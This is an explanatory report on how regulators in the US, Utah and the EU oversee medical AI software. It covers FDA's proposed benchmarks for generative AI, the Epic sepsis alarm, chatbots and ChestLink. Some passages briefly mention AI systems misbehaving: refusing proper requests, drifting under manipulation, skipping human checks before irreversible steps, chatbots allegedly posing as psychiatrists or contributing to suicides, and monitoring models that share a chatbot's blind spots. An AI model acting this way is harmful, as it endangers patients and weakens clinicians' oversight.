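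None of the five categories mentions replacing or retraining the model behind the conversation, which is the change many AI makers would most want to plan for.

### Why so few devices have one

Few AI-enabled devices have a change plan. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues identified 794 such devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises their research letter in JAMA Health Forum.

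The team also checked what the public information on each plan included. It found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The missing elements may be in the plans themselves but not in what FDA and the makers published. Of the plans with notification arrangements, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the product's interface. A clinician who does not reread the instructions could therefore miss a change in how the software behaves.

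Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Timing probably explains some of it, since FDA first finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, two years into the three-year study period, and reissued it in August 2025. To use a plan, a maker must also know before launch what it will want to change, and write acceptance criteria for changes it has not built. A small company with one product may prefer to wait and file a Special 510(k) if needed. The study cannot show how many of the other 751 devices would have benefited, because some makers may not intend to update their models.

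Japan's device law has had a comparable procedure for planned changes since 2020. The regulator confirms a plan for improvements, and the maker then gives notice of each change instead of applying again. In 2023 Britain's regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for change plans with the FDA and Health Canada. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation generally requires the notified body to review significant changes to a certified device. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is closer to the American approach, because changes that the maker specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" requiring a new assessment.

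### Two measures of risk

UpDoc avoided the hardest questions about generative AI by keeping it out of the dosing. FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 contains 26 questions about devices that do not restrict generative AI in this way. The paper is not guidance, and FDA says it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The fullest public account is from Innolitics, which quotes the paper at length but also sells help with FDA submissions and has lobbied for some of the paper's ideas.

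FDA would place each software function on two axes. The first measures how far the function goes towards taking action, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for heart-disease risk.
- It points the user towards a particular action, such as going to an emergency department.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The second axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

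FDA's examples show how the two combine. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high. So does advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. The amount of evidence FDA expects would depend on the function's position, whether or not the function uses a language model.

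Several details would affect how makers write an intended-use statement. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. A function for patients could rank as higher risk than the same function for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can lead to specific instructions. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a harm, as would sending too few.

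Insulin advice ranks high on this grid, yet UpDoc reached the market without clinical testing. These facts may be consistent, depending largely on how FDA defines the function being ranked. "Advise the patient on insulin" belongs near the top, but if the generative part only records readings and passes on instructions from a fixed program, its maker could argue for a much lower position. Companies will have an incentive to define the function narrowly.

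Covington also points out that FDA does not explain which generative functions are medical devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

### Examining software like a doctor

No test can cover every question a patient might ask, so FDA proposes to borrow from medical licensing, where examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills and then watch the doctor at work. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) takes its title from this comparison. The first stage, benchmarking, would run many automated or simulated tests on the finished product in the configuration that patients or clinicians will use. Results for the underlying foundation model alone would not be enough. FDA proposes ten elements, and each maker would use those relevant to its device.

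| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely referral, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Admitting doubt and deferring to a clinician on contested or outdated points |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
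| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear and empathetic language, no coercion, no encouragement to over-trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Stable answers across repeats, rewording and long conversations |
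| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Noticing tool errors, stopping for a human before irreversible steps |

The last element applies to agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Two others, working with numbers and performance across accents, seem the most important tests for UpDoc's voice interface.

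Makers would have to fix their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, which could include language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model. FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products directly, but it acknowledges that public benchmarks have problems. The questions may have been in a model's training data, scores may be too close to the maximum to separate good products from mediocre ones, and the cases may not resemble real patients.

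The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. They are listed here in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the maker runs the device on stored inputs from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody caring for the patients sees its outputs.
3. Standardised patient interactions, with trained actors playing the patients.
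4. Clinician adjudication, in which doctors judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A panel that confers and takes its time will usually do better than one ordinary doctor. A device could therefore pass against the median clinician and fail against the panel, so the choice of standard may matter as much as the choice of study.

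### When another company changes the model

A device maker that builds on another company's foundation model depends on that company's decisions. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the underlying model can influence what the device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running. The device maker may know little about how the model works. If the supplier updated the model to be more cautious about medical topics, a device that used to tell patients clearly to call an ambulance might start to hedge.

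FDA would still hold the device maker responsible. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep a fixed version available (version pinning), but pinning works only until the supplier retires that version. To catch changes made without notice, Innolitics has proposed rerunning a set of performance tests every night and comparing the results.

A device maker could test a modified product against the same benchmarks it passed before sale. According to Innolitics, FDA mentions a change control plan as one mechanism for this. Such a plan must describe changes in advance, which is awkward because the device maker often cannot know what its supplier will do. The plan might describe the change loosely, as a move to the supplier's next version, and specify in detail the tests that version must pass. FDA would then rely on the benchmarks to catch every important difference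 between the two models, and it has not said whether it would accept that.

To reduce the information gap, FDA suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File. The supplier would send FDA confidential information on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups, its guardrails, and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions if the supplier agreed. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective.

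Filing would be voluntary, and FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for a company that sells a general-purpose model, and a promise to give notice of updates would restrict how it runs its main business. Some suppliers might still file to win healthcare customers. The file would also help mainly during review. It would not protect against an unannounced update two years later unless the supplier kept its commitments and the device maker kept testing.

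### More uncertainty before sale

Accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring makes sense only if the monitoring catches problems in time. It could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before sale tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a young company. Monitoring covers the product patients actually use and can find failures nobody predicted. The firm's clients would benefit from cheaper approvals, but the argument has some merit, especially for rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A trial with 900 conversations, as many as there were people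 in IDx-DR's study, would have about a 9% chance of including even one such case.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of monitoring. If 100,000 patients each used the chatbot once a week, about ten would receive dangerous advice every week. Clinicians reading a random 1% of the conversations would have roughly a one in ten chance each week of seeing any of those cases. They would probably need a couple of months to find the first, and by then dozens of patients would have received dangerous advice. Random review alone is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about rare and serious errors. Monitoring would have to concentrate on risky conversations, where automated supervision would probably help most, provided the supervising model does not tend to miss the same errors the chatbot makes.

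The trade looks much better for functions low on the grid, where an error discovered late does little harm. For advice on insulin or chest pain, it would make sense only if FDA could quickly restrict or withdraw a device if monitoring revealed problems.

### More than 500 comments

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on them in *GenAI*. RAPS says the comments offered competing advice. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech*).

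Business groups want clearer rules and more say in writing them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise place similar devices differently. It warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around a category instead of reducing risk. It also wants FDA to keep the grid separate from the legal classes and routes to market.

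The Chamber also objects to the idea of "competency". It would prefer tests of the specific tasks a device performs, because a general label could suggest that the software has human-like ability. This concern about wording is reasonable, but FDA's ten elements are already fairly specific, and testing only a list of tasks would not show how the device responds when a patient asks about something else.

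The Chamber and FDA disagree more sharply about patients. The Chamber opposes treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it, and argues that FDA should consider how the output leads to action, including whether a qualified person checks it first. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. FDA's concern that patients cannot check the output applies fully only to the second. The two positions may be closer than they look, since FDA's presumption and the Chamber's test give the same answer whenever a patient at home acts alone on the advice.

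Doctors and hospitals focused more on who answers for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association says it called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on the last day of the comment period, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In an earlier comment on AI devices generally, the association had pointed to gaps in monitoring after deployment, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

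At least part of the industry agrees with the doctors that manufacturers should be accountable. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, called for this too, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). It also wants manufacturers to use change control plans, and federal and state governments to run joint "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under supervision. Even if everyone agrees that the manufacturer is responsible, a manufacturer that cannot inspect the model inside its product still has a practical problem.

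Industry and medical groups already disagreed before the paper about whether FDA needs any new tools. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, said after a 2024 advisory meeting that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

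Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance documents only later, and that the agency made policy through individual decisions in the meantime. Companies with generative devices may have to do what UpDoc did and design a product that fits an existing predicate.

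## A sepsis alarm used without device clearance

UpDoc's maker went to FDA before selling its app, but much of the software that influences treatment in American hospitals has never been through FDA review. The best-studied example is an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic health records run in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes, this statistical formula uses the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold, the software can alert a nurse or doctor. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

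### Why most alerts were false

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) made the model notorious. The researchers reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The abstract gives the numbers of missed cases and alerts, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

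| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33% and specificity 83%. Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Because stays without sepsis outnumbered septic stays by 14 to 1, the 17% that triggered false alarms far outnumbered the 33% of septic stays that the model caught. An alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. Even if the model had caught 80% of the septic stays with the same number of false alarms, three quarters of its alerts would still have been wrong.

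The paper also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen septic stay gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-septic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that definition predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who has missed it. The original version even used antibiotics as an input. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition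 he considered clinically unhelpful.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals do before switching the model on. It also said their threshold was low, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

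Epic's stronger argument was that the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alarm is meant to help. But the model raised 6,971 alerts in total, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 for each such patient.

### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses a different kind of model, adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust the model with data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

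In the largest independent test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The updated version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the encounters flagged by the updated version were septic, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

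That is a real improvement, but most alerts are still wrong. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different performance.

The 60% figure somewhat overstates the share of cases the model caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, and they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of septic encounters. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. The study's definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may have prompted those orders, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The researchers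 did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

Results also depend on whether the evaluator counts patients or individual scores. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers judge such models once per patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues also judged each score separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours. Judged this way, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86, and the positive predictive value was 2% to 4%, compared with 13% to 26% per patient. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, but a nurse deciding whether to act on a current alert needs the per-score figure.

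### What the cleared tools had to show

The FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool in April 2024, six years after Epic released its alarm. The tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis, combines up to 22 measurements into a score and one of four risk categories. It makes a single prediction for each patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, Prenosis tested it on 746 patients, with three physicians deciding who had sepsis, and its AUC was 0.81, which met the goal of more than 0.75.

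As with IDx-DR, the De Novo decision created a device type with special controls, and makers of uncleared alarms face no comparable requirements. Under these controls, FDA requires makers to test on patients who represent the intended population, keep training and test data separate, justify their performance goals clinically and report results by site and demographic group. They must also test what happens when inputs are missing, a common problem with hospital records. After launch, they must monitor the device's performance in real use, investigate any changes and have a procedure for telling users how well it currently works.

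In April 2026 FDA cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, which is much closer to Epic's product. It uses 115 inputs to monitor every adult in the hospital continuously. The predicate was ImmunoScore, and FDA accepted that continuously monitoring patients not suspected of having sepsis raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Bayesian Health (2026) called the device the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance, which implies that Epic's had not.

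The company tested the device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software screened out the clearly non-septic cases, and physicians judged whether the rest were septic. The device flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters (79.4%) and did not flag 89.5% of the others. The company's goal was for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80% for both rates. The detection rate missed that goal, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%, but FDA cleared the device on the "totality" of its performance. About 3% of encounters were septic, and 11.7% of the individual flags were correct.

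That figure is not comparable with the similar 12% that damaged Epic's reputation, because it counts flags while Epic's counts hospital stays, and sepsis was twice as common in Michigan. About 19% of the encounters Bayesian's device flagged involved sepsis. Epic's second version reached 25% at Emory Healthcare, where sepsis was about as common, but it caught only 60% of cases. Bayesian's test was also more lenient in one respect, because it could count a flag as correct even if sepsis had already begun, whereas Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded scores from after onset.

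These numbers are not enough to conclude that the cleared device is much more accurate than the current uncleared one. Clearance clearly added a target set in advance, a public record that the device missed it, and a duty to keep checking.

### The four conditions

Whether Epic needed clearance depends on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Software that helps clinicians make decisions falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these conditions:

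1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

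Epic could argue that its model needs no clearance under this text. The model mostly uses data from the patient's record, its users are clinicians, and the company says customers have "complete transparency" into how it works.

FDA read the conditions narrowly in 2022. It took "recommendations" to mean a list of options, so software that gave one specific answer counted as a device. It also counted software for urgent decisions as a device. MedTech Dive reports that the agency also thought it should regulate risk scores for particular conditions. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that these limits went beyond what Congress had written.

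FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is a policy of enforcement discretion, and the agency did not change its reading of the law on single answers. For example, a program may now recommend one specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. FDA did not explain how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate.

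FDA staff explained at a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that FDA still considers urgency, but now only when asking whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. A clinician with minutes to act has little time to check the reasoning and is more likely to follow the software, a tendency known as automation bias. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore escape enforcement. The same program becomes a regulated device if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

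FDA's revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists, among its examples of devices, software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Epic's model closely fits that description. But guidance does not bind companies or courts, and listing an example does not stop hospitals from using software they already have. FDA would have to act against a particular product to settle the point.

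### Wristbands and blood pressure

The Cures Act also excludes from the device definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's general wellness policy is similarly lenient toward low-risk hardware and products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, these products rely on FDA's enforcement discretion, whereas the lifestyle software is not legally a device. The difference matters because FDA can withdraw its discretion without new legislation.

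In July 2025 FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. According to the National Law Review, the agency objected in part to the company's promise of "medical grade" insights. Six months later FDA issued a looser wellness policy, which the law firm Blank Rome, in *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, describes as a step back from that position.

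Non-invasive wearables may now show estimates of blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose if the estimates are only for wellness and the product does not replace an authorised medical device. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives the example of a glucose-estimating wearable for people interested in nutrition, which qualifies if its label rules out use by people with diabetes or pre-diabetes. A wearable that measures glucose with tiny needles does not qualify, whatever its maker claims, because FDA does not consider it low-risk.

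FDA issued both January documents without first seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency's commissioner presented the documents as promoting innovation in AI, although neither specifically mentions AI.

### Scribes and chatbots

An ambient scribe drafts the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. It generally falls outside device law, because the Cures Act excludes administrative support and FDA has previously put software that helps with clinical documentation in that category. This changes if the scribe also suggests a diagnosis. FDA's closest example is a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines. FDA can exercise enforcement discretion for that program if a clinician reviews and finalises the text, but not if the program analyses the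 scan itself. Covington notes that FDA's view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear.

Excluding scribes is reasonable to the extent that the doctor reads the draft. But if a scribe changes "no allergy to penicillin" to "allergy to penicillin", or the reverse, the error enters the record that other clinicians and software use later. A sepsis model or a drug-interaction checker would then use it as if it were correct.

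The exclusion for decision support covers only advice to health professionals. On paper, a chatbot that recommends treatment to patients or their carers is a device, because FDA considers any software that does this to be one. A general-purpose chatbot largely avoids this classification because its maker does not offer it for treating disease, even if many people use it that way. The law firm Steptoe reports that FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health, while OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

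States and courts have begun to act in FDA's place. Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists. A dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harm are proceeding together in San Francisco.

### Utah lets software prescribe

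Utah is more permissive. Under agreements with the state, companies can pilot AI that does work normally reserved for a licensed prescriber. One company's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In a second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Nolla calls this a first for the United States.

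*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

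The stages give Utah some evidence before it relaxes supervision, but not much about rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit drops to 0.6%. That limit is probably acceptable for acne creams, but it would be a weak basis for extending the same schedule to drugs that can cause serious harm. Renewals already carry some of that risk, because a patient's kidney function or other medicines may have changed since a doctor first wrote the prescription.

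A state can decide who may prescribe, but its permission does not determine whether the software is a device under federal law. Covington observed that FDA's January guidance did not address AI-generated prescription renewals.

### Wording or risk

There is a good case for not requiring clearance for much of this software. Hospitals rely on programs that warn of drug interactions, remind doctors about overdue screening or match a patient to a published guideline. A clinician can check these outputs quickly, and requiring a submission for each program would slow improvements without preventing many injuries. FDA's 2022 reading also gave developers a perverse incentive to add inferior alternatives to one correct answer, because doing so could keep their software outside device law. Epic's history offers some support for restraint, because outside researchers exposed the weakness of the alarm's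 first version and the company replaced it without an FDA order. The four-site study also found that accuracy varied so much between hospitals that each needs to test the alarm locally, and clearance would not remove that need.

The opposing argument is that the line often depends on wording rather than risk. Calling a wristband's blood-pressure estimate a wellness feature does not make it more accurate, and some people with diabetes will use a glucose estimate even if the label tells them not to. The four conditions for decision support do not cover the software's accuracy, and they address the consequences of an error only indirectly.

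In one of FDA's own examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient is not a device, provided it identifies the studies behind the ranking and gives the doctor the full reports. In another, a program that ranks treatments for depression is a device if it leaves those reports out. Because of this difference in documentation, FDA reviews the depression program but not the chemotherapy program, even though choosing the wrong chemotherapy could easily do more harm.

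FDA would argue that documentation lets doctors catch mistakes, and this does reduce risk. The argument is persuasive for a specialist with an afternoon to choose a treatment, but less persuasive for a busy doctor who has seen the program be right fifty times in a row, for the reasons FDA gives in its own account of automation bias. A risk-based rule would start from the harm a wrong answer could do, as FDA's discussion paper on generative AI proposes.

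Epic's model is a poor example of the wording problem, however, because FDA currently interprets the law as covering sepsis alarms, so the problem there is enforcement. The Cures Act also limits its exclusion in two ways based on risk. It does not exclude software that meets the criteria for Class III, and the health secretary can bring other decision-support software back under device law after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Such a finding needs evidence of harm. Device makers have to report injuries to FDA, but companies whose software is not a device do not, so the secretary would have to depend largely on hospitals and researchers for that evidence.

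## A chest X-ray reader under two EU laws

Epic could argue that its sepsis alarm was not a medical device. In the European Union, the maker of an AI device is more likely to find that two laws cover its software. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and also meets the AI Act's definition of a high-risk AI system, although the duties for that category do not begin until August 2028.

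### What ChestLink does

The software identifies X-rays it can classify as normal with high confidence. It reports those itself and takes them off the radiologists' worklist, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, and radiologists read the rest. Oxipit announced ChestLink's Class IIb CE certificate in a press release, which DOTmed published as *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022). The claim to be first can only be true of radiology, because IDx-DR had been examining retinas without a doctor since 2018. The medical-imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

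Louis Plesner of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. They found no major mistakes, and AuntMinnie reports that the software could have removed up to 28% of the normal images from the radiologists' workload. In Finland, researchers tested it on 10,000 X-rays from primary care. Oxipit's summary, in the company news listed under *Oxipit Secures Brazilian ANVISA Clearance for ChestEye AI Suite*, gives a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, with no critical findings missed. The summary describes the 99.8% as sensitivity for normal studies, but the figures make sense only if it is the share of abnormal X-rays that ChestLink left for a radiologist.

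The low specificity reflects a cautious design. ChestLink cleared about a third of the normal images and passed the rest to radiologists, so its errors mostly took up their time. The risk that a cleared image is abnormal depends on how common abnormal images are where the software is used. Suppose a primary-care centre takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 are abnormal. At the Finnish rates, ChestLink would clear about 255 normal images and, on average, 0.6 abnormal ones, so about one cleared image in 430 would be abnormal. In a hospital where 700 of the 1,000 images are abnormal, it would clear only about 109 normal images and 1.4 abnormal ones, so about one cleared image in 80 would be abnormal.

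### From Rule 11 to incident reports

Rule 11 of the MDR determines the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. It is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes the output as a final diagnosis on which later treatment decisions will depend, so Rule 11 clearly applies. Class IIb suits a product whose typical serious error is a delay in treatment. One could argue for Class III because a delay can make a lung tumour incurable. ChestLink's high sensitivity only partly answers that argument, because it makes errors less likely but Rule 11 depends on how bad an error could be.

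A notified body must certify a Class IIb device, and the certificate lasts for up to five years. During that time the notified body audits the maker at least once a year and must also make at least one unannounced visit.

The maker's clinical evaluation has to connect the software to a benefit for patients. European guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for medical software into three parts. For ChestLink, Oxipit would need to show that the features it looks for are accepted signs of disease, that the software reliably turns an image into the right output, and that the output is accurate and useful for the patients named in the intended purpose. The last part matters because, as the arithmetic above suggests, a hospital could learn little from a primary care study about how many errors to expect among its cleared images.

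After the sale, the maker of a Class IIb device must update a periodic safety report at least once a year with its monitoring results and its current view of the benefits and risks. Monitoring is harder for ChestLink than for most imaging software because nobody looks at the images it clears. When a radiologist reads every image, they can notice disagreements with the software during ordinary work. A tumour ChestLink misses may stay hidden until the patient becomes ill, and even then a doctor has to go back to the old X-ray to discover the error. A hospital can find errors sooner by having radiologists read a sample of the cleared images. At an error rate of one in 430, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two errors.

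Under the MDR's vigilance rules, makers must report serious incidents to national authorities. The normal deadline is 15 days after the maker learns of the incident. It is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

### Why the AI Act treats it as high-risk

The official guide to applying the two laws together is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed it, and the European Commission announced it on 19 June 2025. The guide is not legally binding, and later legislation has made its dates obsolete, but most of its comparison of the two laws still holds.

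Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must need assessment by an outside body under its sector's law. ChestLink meets both because it is itself a medical device, and devices in its class, IIb, need assessment by a notified body. The same is true of any AI device in Class IIa or above. Most Class I software does not meet the second condition, because its maker can certify it alone.

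A device's MDR class decides whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, but high-risk status does not raise its MDR class. Hospitals that build their own software need no notified body if they meet the MDR's conditions for in-house devices. An X-ray reader built in-house under those conditions is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it does the same job as ChestLink. The Medical Device Coordination Group has promised further guidance on such systems.

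High-risk systems must meet Articles 9 to 15, which cover topics from risk management to cybersecurity. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale, and Article 73 requires incident reports. The table compares these duties with the MDR's. The first three columns follow MDCG 2025-6, and the last also draws on the two laws.

| Subject | Where the laws overlap | What the AI Act adds | What conflicts or fits badly |
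|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | A continuous process throughout the product's life | Risks to fundamental rights and from biased data | The MDR weighs risks against medical benefit, and a risk to rights is hard to put on that scale |
| Data (Art. 10) | Evidence that represents the intended patients | Rules for training, validation and test data, and a search for bias | "Validation" data helps tune a model under the AI Act, while device engineers validate a finished product |
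| Technical file (Art. 11) | Design, software and test results | Data governance, main design choices, computing resources | Little, since one file can serve both laws |
| Records (Art. 12) | Traceability | Automatic logs of what the system did | The MDR traces the device through the supply chain |
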